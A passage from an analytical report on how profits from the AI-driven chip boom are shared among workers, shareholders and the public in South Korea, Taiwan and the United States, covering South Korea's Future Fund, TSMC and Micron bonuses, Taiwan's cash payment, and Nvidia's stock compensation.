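He thought this boom could last longer than earlier ones because AI agents and robots would add to the demand for memory that already comes from training in data centers. South Korea could then earn excess profits for many years. Without a policy to spread the gains, he expected most of them to go to shareholders of memory companies, key engineers and people with assets in and around Seoul.

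Kim did not propose a specific payment. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026), he listed several possible uses:

- startup capital for young people
- a basic income for farming and fishing communities
- support for artists
- higher pensions for the elderly
- education accounts to help people adapt to AI

His model was Norway, which began saving its oil revenue in a public fund in the 1990s. He acknowledged that South Korea's situation was different but said both countries faced the question of how to share lasting excess profits.

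The half-century argument is a good reason to tax chipmakers, but it helps little in deciding how much to tax them, because carmakers and shipbuilders relied on the same schools and roads. Other groups can also use it to claim a special share. Moon Geum-joo, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, said in April that some of the gains should go to rural communities because they had borne the cost of free trade agreements.

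### A new levy or existing taxes

The Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell by as much as 5.1 percent on May 12, after approaching 8,000 points. Foreign news reports named Kim's proposal as one cause. Investors were also worried about the threatened strike at Samsung, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the proposal caused.

Press reports also left unclear whether the plan meant a new levy on chipmakers or spending from tax they already owed. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) describes it both as returning part of the chipmakers' excess profits and as redistributing some of the tax on those profits. The government later estimated that Samsung and SK hynix would make a combined operating profit of 638 trillion won ($471 billion) in 2026. A new 5 percent levy on that profit would take about 32 trillion won from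 the companies. Spending the same amount from tax they already owe would cost them nothing extra but would leave less for other public services or for repaying debt.

Kim's words mostly support the reading that he wanted to use excess tax revenue rather than impose a new tax. He asked how the country should use record excess tax revenue, and said that without such revenue the national dividend would be a hollow idea. But he also wrote about sharing "structural excess profits", which a nervous investor could easily have taken to mean a new tax. The presidential office said the post was Kim's personal opinion and was unrelated to any internal review.

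Park Su-young, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, called the idea socialist. He asked where companies would find money to invest if they gave their operating profit to unions and the public. That would be a fair question about a large new levy, but it doesn't apply to tax that companies already have to pay.

Park also objected that memory is cyclical and nobody knows when the boom will end. This is a serious problem for either version, because a basic income or a higher pension is a permanent commitment and the windfall might last only two or three years. The government could save the windfall and pay citizens only the investment returns, but those payments would be small, as the sums below show.

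The leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also suggested taxing AI companies to fund some form of universal basic income, according to Semafor. Kim's proposal differed because it concerned a supplier of AI hardware that was already earning enormous profits.

### From dividend to fund

On July 5 the presidential chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced a "future response fund" for the additional tax revenue and said the government must not spend the money carelessly (Yi, 2026, *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*). The fund would support people in their 20s and 30s and finance three "megaprojects" in semiconductors, data centers and physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines such as robots. Kim had wanted to return some of the gains to citizens, whereas Kang called the money a source of investment for future generations.

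The fund draws on windfall revenue and excess tax revenue. The budget ministry defines windfall revenue as tax receipts above their long-term trend, which it calculates from the average growth rate of the past ten years. Excess tax revenue is the amount collected above the official forecast for the year.

Suppose domestic tax receipts were 300 trillion won last year and have grown by an average of 5 percent a year, so the trend for this year is 315 trillion won. If the ministry forecasts 400 trillion won, it counts 85 trillion won as windfall revenue and sends it to the fund. If it then collects 420 trillion won, the 20 trillion won above the forecast is excess revenue, even if it comes from the same boom, and the ministry can use it for a supplementary budget, debt repayment or the fund.

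The People Power Party called the new term wordplay and said the government should use the existing legal one. The two terms describe different things, but the new one lets the government set money aside based on a forecast, before companies have paid it. According to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026), the fund is expected to start with 201.5 trillion won ($152 billion). Of this, 158.5 trillion won is windfall revenue forecast for 2027, and 39.2 trillion won is excess revenue from 2026.

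### What the fund will pay for

The National Assembly approved the Future Fund with the 2027 budget on December 2. *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (임, 2026) lists the amounts for each account.

| Part of the fund | 2027 (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| Young people | 6.4 |
| Growth industries | 13.7 |
| Regions | 9.8 |
| Education and talent | 9.0 |
| Reserve | 129.2 |
| Remainder (calculated) | 33.3 |
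| **Total** | **201.5** |

The remainder seems to go mainly to other parts of the budget and to reducing government borrowing. The youth account covers needs such as jobs and housing. Besides the megaprojects, the government wants to support seven other fields, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026). Three are in energy (small nuclear reactors, fusion and renewables), and the others are quantum technology, aerospace, biotechnology and the supply of advanced materials and parts. Some of the tax on chip profits will therefore go back into the chip industry.

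The September draft also included a child allowance and grants for marriages and births. These were the closest thing in the fund to Kim's dividend. In the December deal, lawmakers moved 11 programs worth 6.9 trillion won, including these three, to the general budget and other public funds. Families can still receive the money, but it no longer comes directly from the chip windfall.

Other items in the draft were hard to connect with the country's future, such as 5.7 billion won ($4.3 million) for ministers' and vice ministers' official residences and 100 billion won for allowances and incentives at public institutions (김, 2026, *200조 넘보는 미래기금…‘쌓는 법’은 있는데 ‘쓰는 곳’은*). These sums are tiny relative to the fund, but they support the suspicion that ministries will use it for ordinary expenses.

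### Schools and local governments

Much of the windfall would once have gone automatically to schools and local governments. Since 1972, education offices have received a fixed share of domestic tax revenue, currently 20.79 percent. Local governments receive another 19.24 percent. Under these rules, education offices would have received about 33 trillion won of the 158.5 trillion won windfall, and local governments about 30.5 trillion won.

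The government proposed to stop giving schools a fixed share of tax revenue. The new grant would depend on economic growth and the number of children, and could not fall from one year to the next (Jun, 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). There is a good case for this, since the number of people aged 3 to 17 fell by a third between 2010 and 2025, and higher memory prices don't make schools more expensive to run. Regional education chiefs and civic groups still want to keep the fixed share, partly because the Future Fund's education account can also support universities, early childhood education and adult learning.

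Local governments would still receive 19.24 percent of domestic tax, but the calculation would exclude money set aside for the fund. If domestic tax is 100 and 30 goes to the fund, their grant would fall from 19.24 to about 13.47. The regional account would return some of this money as funding for particular projects. This is a poor substitute for an ordinary grant of the same size, because a city can spend the grant on whatever it needs but must choose the projects with a ministry in Seoul.

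### The opposition's conditions

박 reports that the People Power Party first demanded that the government drop the whole fund. The party wanted to use the money to repay debt, and called the fund a reservoir that would let the government avoid parliamentary control. The Democratic Party called it a reservoir that would stabilize public finances (신, 2026, *미래대응기금 두고 여야 충돌…“재정 안정화 저수지” vs “편법 저수지”*).

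The two parties reached a deal on the last day for passing the budget. The government had wanted the power to change any of the fund's major spending items by up to 30 percent without asking the Assembly again. The deal lowered the limit to 20 percent, the same as for other public funds that run programs. The fund can also use its reserve to repay government bonds, and the limit doesn't apply to those repayments.

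The parties cut spending on the fund's programs from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion won and reduced planned borrowing by another 5 trillion won. The People Power Party also says it restored 10 trillion won of local grants. This is probably the 10.8 trillion won that local governments will get from 2026's excess revenue, or 19.24 percent of the 56.2 trillion won of domestic tax above the forecast.

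The budget passed by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. According to *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026), the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party complained that committee review of the fund had practically stopped. It said the parties had moved disputed projects to a small group that kept no transcript, and the leaders of the two big parties then settled the deal in private. This was an awkward start for the fund because its critics mainly fear weak parliamentary control.

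### Saving and borrowing at the same time

The fund has to pay for programs every year and also keep enough money for a slump. The National Assembly's budget office expects above-trend revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. With no new money, the 129.2 trillion won reserve would cover programs at 39 trillion won a year for a little over three years, leaving nothing for a revenue shortfall. Windfall revenue in 2028 and investment returns would make the reserve last longer, but spending on programs would still reduce the money available for a slump.

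A reserve of 129.2 trillion won is large if it is only for emergencies, since it is about one and a half times the combined shortfalls of 2023 and 2024. The government can hold it as deposits or invest it in assets such as shares and bonds. Korean shares would be a particularly bad choice, because a slump in memory chips would probably lower their price just as the government needed to sell them.

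Lee Tae-suk, an economist at the state-funded Korea Development Institute (KDI), said the country should consider new fiscal institutions because the size and uncertainty of the revenue increase went well beyond the normal range. He thought the Future Fund could protect long-term investments from sudden cuts, but could also split public money into too many separate funds and give policymakers too much discretion.

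The transfer of the 11 programs shows why separate funds are a problem. Housing for young people was a Future Fund program in September but belonged to the national housing fund by December. When several funds can pay for the same program, lawmakers find it harder to see its total cost or compare it with other uses of the money. The 20 percent limit addresses part of Lee's concern about discretion but does not reduce fragmentation.

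Several economists objected to building a huge reserve while increasing government debt. Hwang Sung-hyun of Incheon National University called this the fund's fundamental flaw in *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충* (박, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the government still ran a deficit of 32.0 trillion won, excluding social security funds. The 2027 budget increases spending by 13.3 percent to 825 trillion won ($621 billion), and national debt will reach 1,509.5 trillion won, or 48 percent of GDP.

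Borrowing 10 trillion won and saving it leaves the state's net debt unchanged at first, but the state loses money over time if it pays more interest than the savings earn. If the government pays 3 percent on its bonds and earns 2 percent on safe deposits, holding 129.2 trillion won in reserve costs it about 1.3 trillion won a year. Riskier investments might earn more than 3 percent, but the reserve would then be less dependable in a slump. The reserve gives the government cash when revenue collapses and lets it avoid cutting programs suddenly. That benefit is modest for a country that can normally borrow without difficulty, so repaying more debt would probably be a better use of at least part of the reserve.

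### How Norway and Alaska handle their windfalls

| | South Korea's Future Fund | Norway's oil fund | Alaska Permanent Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | Tax revenue above trend or forecast | State oil and gas revenue | At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income |
| Who decides on spending | The Assembly approves a yearly plan, which the government can adjust by up to 20 percent per item | Parliament, following a fiscal guideline | The legislature, which cannot spend the principal |
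| Is the capital preserved? | No such requirement | Yes, as a policy: spending should follow the expected real return of about 3 percent | Yes, under the state constitution |
| Do citizens receive cash? | No | No | Yes, a yearly dividend |

Norway spends part of its fund through the ordinary budget instead of paying citizens a dividend, so people benefit through public services and lower taxes. Parliament can spend more than 3 percent in a bad year and is supposed to spend less in a good one. Because the money passes through one budget, lawmakers have to compare an oil-funded program with every other program. This avoids much of the fragmentation that worries Lee.

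Under Norway's guideline, South Korea could spend about 6 trillion won a year from a fund of 201.5 trillion won. It plans to spend more than six times that on the fund's programs in 2027 alone. If it divided the 6 trillion won equally among about 52 million people, each would get around 116,000 won ($88) a year. A one-time payout of the whole fund would give each person about 3.9 million won. A meaningful permanent dividend would require a much bigger fund and many more years of windfall revenue.

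Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its Permanent Fund since 1982. The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. Lawmakers now set the dividend each year when they decide how to divide the money between residents and public services. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a special energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025. Paying cash gives every resident a reason to care about the fund, but it also encourages politicians to promise larger payments.

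A deeper problem with Kim's comparison is that South Korea can't safely tax chip profits at anything like Norway's rate on oil, though it can save its tax revenue as Norway does. Oil in the ground resembles Marshall's irreplaceable stones. Norway can tax the profits from it at 78 percent, partly because companies can't move the oil to another country. Memory plants, however, wear out, and companies can build the next ones abroad.

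Ireland is a closer match, because three corporate groups paid 46 percent of its corporate tax in 2024. As 김 explains, it created two funds that year. One saves for aging and climate costs, and the government can't withdraw anything from it before 2041. The other mainly supports public spending in a downturn and holds safer assets that are easy to sell. South Korea has put its reserve and its spending programs in one fund, with no comparable ban on early withdrawals.

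### Tax credits for chipmakers

Tax credits reduce what the state collects from the chipmakers. Since 2025, large companies have been able to deduct 20 percent of the cost of qualifying chip plants and equipment from their corporate tax, and another credit covers part of their research spending. Samsung and SK hynix together plan to invest at least 104.3 trillion won in chips in 2026. If all of it qualified, the 20 percent credit would be worth about 21 trillion won ($16 billion). The true figure could be lower because overseas plants don't qualify, or higher if SK hynix spends more.

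A credit of 21 trillion won would equal about a tenth of the corporate tax forecast for 2027, or more than half of what the Future Fund will spend on programs that year. The receipts in the first table are already net of such credits, so the state still gains a great deal from the boom. But the credits give the public a more specific claim on chip profits than Kim's half-century argument does, because most other taxpayers don't receive them.

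The credits may not increase investment much, because a company with an operating margin of 70 or 80 percent already has a strong incentive to build. Much of the credit probably goes to plants that the company would have built anyway. The better argument for the credits is that they influence where a company builds, since other countries also subsidize chip plants.

In August 2026 the finance ministry proposed a further tax credit for domestic production in six fields, including semiconductors, according to Samil PwC's *2026년 세제개편안* (2026). A memory plant that already runs around the clock can't produce more in response. Such support might matter more in a slump, when companies cut production and cancel projects, but they also owe little tax then to deduct a credit from.

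## TSMC and Taiwan

TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has no strong union and no bonus agreement with its workers. Yet its board gave them the equivalent of 10.7 percent of operating profit for 2025, slightly more than SK hynix's unions had won. The Taiwanese government owns part of TSMC and taxes its profits, and in 2025 politicians argued over whether to pay part of a budget surplus to residents in cash.

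### A bonus set by the board

Taiwan's Company Act requires companies to state in their articles of incorporation how much profit they will share with employees, but lets them choose the amount. TSMC's articles set a minimum of 1 percent of annual profit and reserve at least 30 percent of the shared money for entry-level employees, according to its annual report.

The board pays employees far more than one percent of profit. TSMC (2026) announced NT$206.1 billion ($6.6 billion) in bonuses and profit sharing for 2025, while one percent of that year's profit of roughly NT$2 trillion would have been about NT$20 billion. Employees received half of the total in bonuses after each quarter, and the other half was due in July 2026 as profit sharing.

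| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses and profit sharing (NT$ billion) | 140.6 | 206.1 |
| Operating profit (NT$ billion, calculated) | 1,323 | 1,935 |
| Bonuses as a share of operating profit | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| Bonuses as a share of net income | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Average per employee in Taiwan (NT$ million) | 2.00 | 2.64 |

The operating profits were calculated from the revenue and margins in TSMC's *2026 Annual Shareholders' Meeting Meeting Agenda* (2026). Taipei Times (2026) calculated the average bonus of NT$2.64 million (about $85,000) using an estimated 78,000 employees in Taiwan. Dividing by all 90,557 people TSMC employed worldwide gives NT$2.28 million, which is too low if overseas subsidiaries run their own bonus schemes.

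### One percentage point less

In the first half of 2026, TSMC's employee bonuses grew more slowly than its profit. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q2 employee bonuses rise more than 50% year-on-year* (2026) puts the bonuses at NT$70.35 billion, up 54.3 percent from a year earlier. That was 5.5 percent of TSMC's net income for the period, which was NT$1,279 billion according to its board's announcements of May and August 2026. The NT$70.35 billion appears to be only the half of the bonuses that TSMC pays during the year. If an equal amount follows in 2027, the total would be 11.0 percent of net income.

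TSMC appears to set the bonus as a percentage of net income and to have lowered that percentage, since the bonus was exactly 12 percent of net income in one year and exactly 11 percent in the next. At the old rate, employees would have earned another NT$12.8 billion ($400 million) in six months, or about NT$164,000 each.

Some employees complained online in June that TSMC had cut their share while the pay of its chairman, C.C. Wei, had jumped, the Liberty Times reported. Wei replied that the board's pay committee had proposed his pay after comparing it with international levels. According to TechNews, he called the bonus dispute a small misunderstanding and said TSMC also had responsibilities to shareholders and society.

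Wei told shareholders that employee profit sharing had grown by 30 percent a year since 2023 and would grow by more than 30 percent in 2026, FTV News reported. The average payment for 2025 rose by roughly that much, but the total rose more, by 47 percent, because TSMC had more employees. His answer is compatible with the employees' complaint, because bonuses can grow while shrinking as a percentage of profit if profit grows faster.

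The bigger bonus seems to have calmed some of the anger. In August a junior engineer posted about receiving a bonus of more than NT$400,000, according to 三立新聞網's *台積分紅基層就領40萬！這大廠卻不滿分紅同業墊底 傳8成員工挺罷工*. Two months earlier, 三立新聞網 had reported that some employees were talking about forming a union, but its report relied largely on anonymous online posts.

### Strikes or job offers

For 2025, the average TSMC employee in Taiwan earned a bonus of about $85,000, close to the $95,000 at SK hynix. The gap will be much wider for 2026. TSMC's net income in the third quarter was NT$763.1 billion (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). If the fourth quarter matches it and bonuses stay at 11 percent of net income, the average will be about NT$4 million ($124,000), compared with about $580,000 at SK hynix. At that rate, TSMC's third-quarter bonuses equal 9.6 percent of operating profit, only slightly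 below SK hynix's percentage. Most of the difference comes from SK hynix's much larger profit per employee.

TSMC's record is good evidence that a company will share about a tenth of its profit without a strike threat. TSMC already shared that much for 2024, before SK hynix removed its cap. Taiwanese chip companies began sharing profits in the 1980s to attract engineers, and for many years paid them mostly in shares. Until 2008, accounting rules let a company record those shares at face value, usually NT$10, and treat them as a distribution of profit instead of a cost. It could give an engineer shares worth NT$600,000 on the market and record them as NT$100,000.

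Competition for engineers is still strong. Nvidia is hiring in Taiwan, and Digital Today links the Korean bonuses to the same competition. But rivals' job offers explain high salaries better than they explain a fixed share of profit, because those offers don't automatically rise with TSMC's profit. The cut from 12 to 11 percent fits this, since TSMC could lower the percentage and still pay everyone more.

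Micron's dispute in Taiwan weakens the case that competition for workers alone explains the size of chipmakers' bonuses there. Micron hires from the same labor market, yet its unions in Taiwan consider its bonuses the worst in the industry. In September, it offered its largest rewards package in Taiwan so far (Han, 2026, *Micron's record Taiwan payout fails to end union demand*). The union rejected it and kept demanding a long-term 15 percent share of operating profit (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Micron Taiwan union rejects one-time reward package*).

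Workers at Micron's Taoyuan plant went on strike for one day on October 22. About 70 percent of the Taoyuan union's members then voted against a new profit-sharing offer, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Taoyuan Union Members Reject Profit-Sharing Proposal* (2026). Micron's two unions represent 12,000 of its 15,000 workers in Taiwan. As of late October, Micron had not matched TSMC's formula, despite competition and its large union membership.

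TSMC may also share profit partly to keep its workers from organizing. Its operating profit in the third quarter was about NT$9.5 billion ($300 million) a day, so even a short strike could be very expensive. A company can respond to that risk before its workers have a strong union. TSMC says it respects employees' freedom of association, and it holds regular labor-management meetings.

Some of TSMC's bonus is probably ordinary pay. Suppose an engineer could earn NT$2.5 million a year elsewhere, and TSMC pays a salary of NT$1.2 million plus a bonus of NT$2.64 million. The first NT$1.3 million of the bonus brings the engineer up to the outside wage, and the remaining NT$1.34 million is rent sharing. The Korean figures have the same problem, but it matters less in 2026 because bonuses there are so much larger than salaries.

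Competition for engineers therefore seems to be the main reason TSMC shares profit, while a union matters more to whether the company can change the terms. SK hynix's workers had to accept stock in place of some cash, but they keep their tenth of operating profit until 2034. TSMC's workers lost a twelfth of their share of profit without a vote.

### Who owns TSMC

The Taiwanese government helped found TSMC in 1987 and originally owned nearly half of it. The government's National Development Fund still held 6.38 percent in December 2025. Foreign investors owned more than 70 percent, some of it through depositary receipts, which trade in New York and represented 20.5 percent of TSMC's shares. Singapore's government held another 2.1 percent, and Norway's central bank, which manages the Norwegian oil fund, held 1.8 percent.

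The table shows how TSMC divided its 2025 profit. The tax estimate uses a rate of about 16.5 percent, the midpoint of TSMC's forecast for the year.

| TSMC, 2025 | NT$ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit before bonuses | 2,141 | Calculated |
| Bonuses and profit sharing | −206 | Reported |
| **Operating profit** | **1,935** | Calculated from margin |
| Interest and other income | +123 | Calculated |
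| Corporate tax | −340 | Estimated |
| **Net income** | **1,718** | Reported |
| Dividends for the year | −571 | Reported |
| **Kept** | **1,147** | Calculated |

TSMC paid shareholders NT$22 a share for 2025, or NT$571 billion ($18 billion) in total, which was a third of its net income. It bought back no shares. The dividend for the first half of 2026 was NT$14 a share, or 28 percent of net income, so the portion of profit paid out to shareholders fell, as did the workers' portion. TSMC is spending heavily on new plants, and its board approved about $45 billion of investment in February 2026 alone.

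TSMC aims to raise its dividend steadily, so in a slump shareholders could receive the same dividend while employees' bonuses shrank. But shareholders also bear the risk of a fall in the share price. The price rose from NT$950 to NT$2,425 in the year to June 2026, a gain of 67 times the dividend for 2025.

The National Development Fund's part of TSMC's 2025 dividends was about NT$36 billion ($1.2 billion). Its stake in the company was worth about NT$4 trillion ($125 billion) at the June share price. The stake gives the public a share of TSMC's rents without a new tax, but the dividends would come to only about NT$1,560 ($50) for each of Taiwan's 23.3 million residents.

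### Tax and the NT$10,000 payment

Taiwan's corporate tax rate is 20 percent, but tax credits reduce what chipmakers pay. Under a 2023 law, companies with large research budgets can deduct from their tax 25 percent of qualifying research spending and 5 percent of the cost of advanced production equipment. The two credits can't exceed half of the company's tax for the year. TSMC spent NT$246 billion on research in 2025, so the research credit would be worth about NT$62 billion ($2 billion) if all of it qualified. South Korea's 20 percent credit for plants and equipment is much more generous to a company building factories.

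The state also taxes dividends. If 70 percent of TSMC's dividends for 2025 went to foreigners, withholding tax at the standard 21 percent rate would raise about NT$84 billion, though tax treaties reduce the rate for some investors.

In 2024, strong corporate profits and heavy share trading helped push Taiwan's tax receipts about NT$528 billion ($16 billion) above the budget. The opposition Kuomintang and Taiwan People's Party, which together controlled the legislature, wanted to return part of the money to the public. President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party government preferred to spend it on areas such as defense, help for companies hurt by American tariffs, and support for the state power company.

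The legislature passed a law in July 2025 that gave each resident NT$10,000 (about $320), at a total cost of roughly NT$236 billion. Premier Cho Jung-tai objected that the constitution did not allow lawmakers to add spending to the government's plans. The vote came two weeks before the first recall elections against Kuomintang lawmakers, all of which failed. The government eventually carried out the law and began payments in November.

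Cho's constitutional objection was serious, but his party was in a weak position to oppose cash payments in principle because its own government had paid every resident NT$6,000 from an earlier surplus in 2023. The better objection is that revenue above the budget is not necessarily spare, since the state has debts and other needs. The opposition could answer that the government had repeatedly underestimated its revenue and so left large sums outside the normal budget debate.

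The payment cost only about 15 percent more than TSMC's bonuses for 2025 but went to some 23 million people instead of 78,000. The average TSMC employee's bonus equaled the payments to 264 residents. A flat payment also helps poorer people most relative to their income. But this was a one-time payment, and the law set no rule for future surpluses, so each new surplus can restart the same dispute.

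### Workers outside the chip industry

Taiwan's statistics office put median annual pay in industry and services at about NT$525,000 ($17,000) in 2023. The average TSMC bonus for 2025 was five times that amount, not including salary. CommonWealth Magazine's *Micron’s Pay Packages Show Just How Wide Taiwan’s AI Wage Gap* (2026) describes a "K-shaped economy", in which some people's incomes rise quickly while others fall behind. Micron's workers earn far more than most people in Taiwan, but want the larger share of profit that workers at other chip companies receive.

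Taiwan's economy grew by more than 8 percent in 2025, while regular monthly pay rose by roughly 3 percent before inflation. This comparison somewhat understates workers' gains because regular pay excludes annual bonuses. But bonuses are largest in the industries doing best, so including them would raise average pay more than a typical worker's pay. Economic growth also includes profits that companies keep or pay to foreign shareholders.

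The boom can affect people who never work for a chipmaker by raising housing prices. Property prices in Nanzih, a district of the southern city of Kaohsiung, jumped after TSMC announced a plant there in 2021. The supply of land near a plant is fixed, so some of the engineers' bonuses go to the people who already own it. A median earner who saved a fifth of their pay would need 25 years to save what an average TSMC employee received in bonuses for 2025. Low interest rates and investors also raised property prices in many parts of Taiwan.

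The government says the gains spread partly through the minimum wage, which it has raised every year since 2017. The monthly minimum rose 47 percent, from NT$20,008 in 2016 to NT$29,500 ($940) in 2026. This helps the lowest-paid workers, and unlike the cash payment, it continues every month. It does less for workers on median pay, who already earn almost 50 percent more than the minimum. The latest increase was only about 3 percent, far below the growth in TSMC's profits or its employees' bonuses.

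## Chip firms and the government in the United States

Nvidia's employees, like TSMC's, share in the AI boom without a union. Nvidia promises them a number of shares and delivers them over the following years, usually after the price has risen. In the year to January 2026, employees received stock worth $22.2 billion, although Nvidia recorded a cost of only $6.4 billion. The American government taxes chip profits under general law. Since 2025 it has also negotiated with individual companies, seeking a share of Nvidia's sales to China and taking a 10% stake in Intel.

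### One grant over four years

Nvidia pays its staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to employees who stay with the company. Employees generally receive the shares in stages ("vesting") over four years, according to *Stock-Based Compensation*, a note in Nvidia's annual accounts. Nvidia doesn't use a formula to tie these awards to profit, and it doesn't negotiate their total with a union.

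Nvidia granted shares at an average price of $37.41 in fiscal 2024, which ended in January 2024. The average rose to $87.99 in fiscal 2025, $133.97 in fiscal 2026 and $183.74 in the first half of fiscal 2027, according to the company.

Suppose an engineer received 4,000 shares at $37.41, worth about $150,000, and a quarter of them vest each year. The table uses each later year's average grant price as a rough share price. For the last year, the assumed price is $217.39, which Google listed in autumn 2026.

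| Fiscal year | Cost in the accounts | Value of 1,000 shares at vesting |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $37,410 | $87,990 |
| 2026 | $37,410 | $133,970 |
| 2027 | $37,410 | $183,740 |
| 2028 (assumed price) | $37,410 | $217,390 |
| **Total** | **$149,640** | **$623,090** |

A colleague who joined in early fiscal 2027 with a grant of the same value would get 814 shares, worth about $177,000 at $217.39. If the price fell to $100, the first engineer's last 1,000 shares would still be worth more than twice their starting value, while the newcomer's shares would have lost nearly half of theirs. How much an Nvidia employee gains from the boom depends heavily on when they were hired.

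Nvidia employees can also put up to 25 percent of their earnings into discounted shares. They pay 85 percent of the price at the start of a two-year period or on the day of purchase, whichever is lower. In fiscal 2026 they bought 13 million shares at an average of $49.13, while Nvidia paid an average of $143 a share to buy back its stock.

### Who pays for the difference

Under accounting rules, a company values a stock grant at the share price on the day it promises the shares, and spreads that cost over the vesting period. It does not revise the figure when the price rises, because the employee is considered to already hold something close to a share, which makes any later gain an investment return. Nvidia's reported cost is therefore a fair measure of what it promised its staff, but a poor one of what they received.

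| Fiscal year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit ($ billion) | 33.0 | 81.5 | 130.4 |
| Stock pay, cost in the accounts ($ billion) | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| As a share of operating profit | 10.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Stock pay, value at vesting ($ billion) | 8.2 | 15.1 | 22.2 |
| As a share of operating profit | 25% | 19% | 17% |

The stock that Nvidia's staff received in fiscal 2026 was worth a larger share of operating profit at vesting than SK hynix's bonus formula gives its employees. Nvidia had about 42,000 employees at the end of that year, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Review* (2026), so the average was about $529,000 of stock per employee. The pay of Jensen Huang, the chief executive at the time, hardly affects this average. The Energy Mag puts it at $162.2 million including share gains, less than 1 percent of the total.

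The share has since fallen. In the first half of fiscal 2027, the recorded cost was $3.95 billion, or 3.4 percent of operating profit. Employees received 63 million shares that Nvidia had granted at an average price of $54.60. Nvidia withheld some of them for tax at a value of about $197 each, and at that price all 63 million were worth roughly $12.4 billion, or 10.6 percent of operating profit. As the lowest-priced grants run out, the average grant price of unvested shares has risen, from $44.75 in January 2025 to $120.41 in July 2026, and employees will need further rises in the share price to repeat their earlier gains.

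Nvidia's other shareholders bear most of the difference between the recorded cost of stock pay and its market value, because each new share reduces their stake in the company. Nvidia can prevent this by buying shares back, but then it pays the market price. In fiscal 2026 it issued about 108 million shares to staff and bought back 282 million for $40.4 billion, so about 38 percent of the buyback, or $15.5 billion, only offset the new shares. Nvidia also withheld some shares from employees and paid $7.9 billion in tax on their behalf. After subtracting the $0.6 billion employees paid for discounted stock, the cash cost of stock pay was about $22.7 billion, more than three times the recorded expense.

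The government bears a smaller part of the cost, because American companies can generally deduct the value of stock at vesting from their taxable profit. Deducting the $22.2 billion could have reduced Nvidia's federal tax by up to $4.7 billion at the 21 percent rate. But employees owe income tax on the same shares, and the $7.9 billion withheld for them exceeded that reduction, although some of it went to other countries. As in South Korea, paying staff can bring in more tax than leaving the money in the company.

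Nvidia's stock grants also discourage employees from leaving. The 168 million shares that had not vested by July were worth $36.5 billion at $217.39 each, or about $870,000 per employee. A rival would have to compensate a recruit for losing these shares. Only 3.7 percent of Nvidia's staff left in fiscal 2026. The grants cover few factory workers, because other companies make Nvidia's chips and assemble its servers.

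Nvidia paid its shareholders only $974 million in dividends in fiscal 2026. In 2026 it raised the quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share (NVIDIA, 2026). Dividends and buybacks totaled about $74 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2027, or 40 percent of net income. The board approved another $150 billion of buybacks in September, according to NVIDIA. Nvidia also spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the first half of the year, nearly as much as it returned to its shareholders in that period.

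### Micron

Micron is the closest American match to the Korean memory makers, but its employees have no contract that gives them a fixed percentage of profit. They can earn a yearly bonus based on their salary and the company's results, and many also receive stock. In fiscal 2025, which ended in August, Micron recorded about $1 billion of stock pay, roughly a tenth of its $9.8 billion operating profit. That was a much higher proportion than at Nvidia, but it averaged only about $19,000 for each of Micron's roughly 53,000 employees.

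As at Nvidia, stock grants were soon worth more than their recorded cost. Micron's share price more than doubled between the end of August and the end of December 2025, so a grant made that summer more than doubled in value.

In response to the Korean bonuses, Micron's unions in Taiwan demanded 15 percent of operating profit and went on strike. If Micron had paid 15 percent of its fiscal 2025 profit to all its employees worldwide, each would have received about $28,000. Micron's American chip plants have traditionally had no unions, so workers there have had no one to negotiate a similar share for them.

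During the last slump, in December 2022, Micron suspended bonuses for 2023, and it soon raised its planned job cuts to about 15 percent of its workforce. A profit-linked bonus would also have disappeared that year, because Micron made a loss. But unlike SK hynix's workers, Micron's do not know what they will receive when profits return, because management decides.

Micron's shareholders received little cash. The company paid dividends of 46 cents a share for fiscal 2025, or about $520 million, which was 6 percent of net income. It made no significant buybacks. Micron spent most of the money on new plants, and the government is helping to pay for those in the United States. Micron's grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, are worth up to about $6.4 billion.

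### A cut of chip sales to China

Nvidia needs an export license to sell powerful AI chips to China. In August 2025 President Donald Trump's administration licensed sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export rules. Officials said they expected at least 15 percent of the revenue from those sales, and they demanded the same of AMD for its MI308 chip.

According to Nvidia's annual review, the government never published a rule requiring the company to pay 15 percent of its H20 sales. News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told Congress he had informed the administration that the company would not pay because he saw no legal basis for it. Nvidia's sales under the H20 licenses were only about $60 million, so 15 percent would have been $9 million. AMD sold more,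 about $390 million in the last quarter of 2025, so 15 percent would have been about $59 million.

Teter had good reason to object, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law bars the government from charging for processing a license application.

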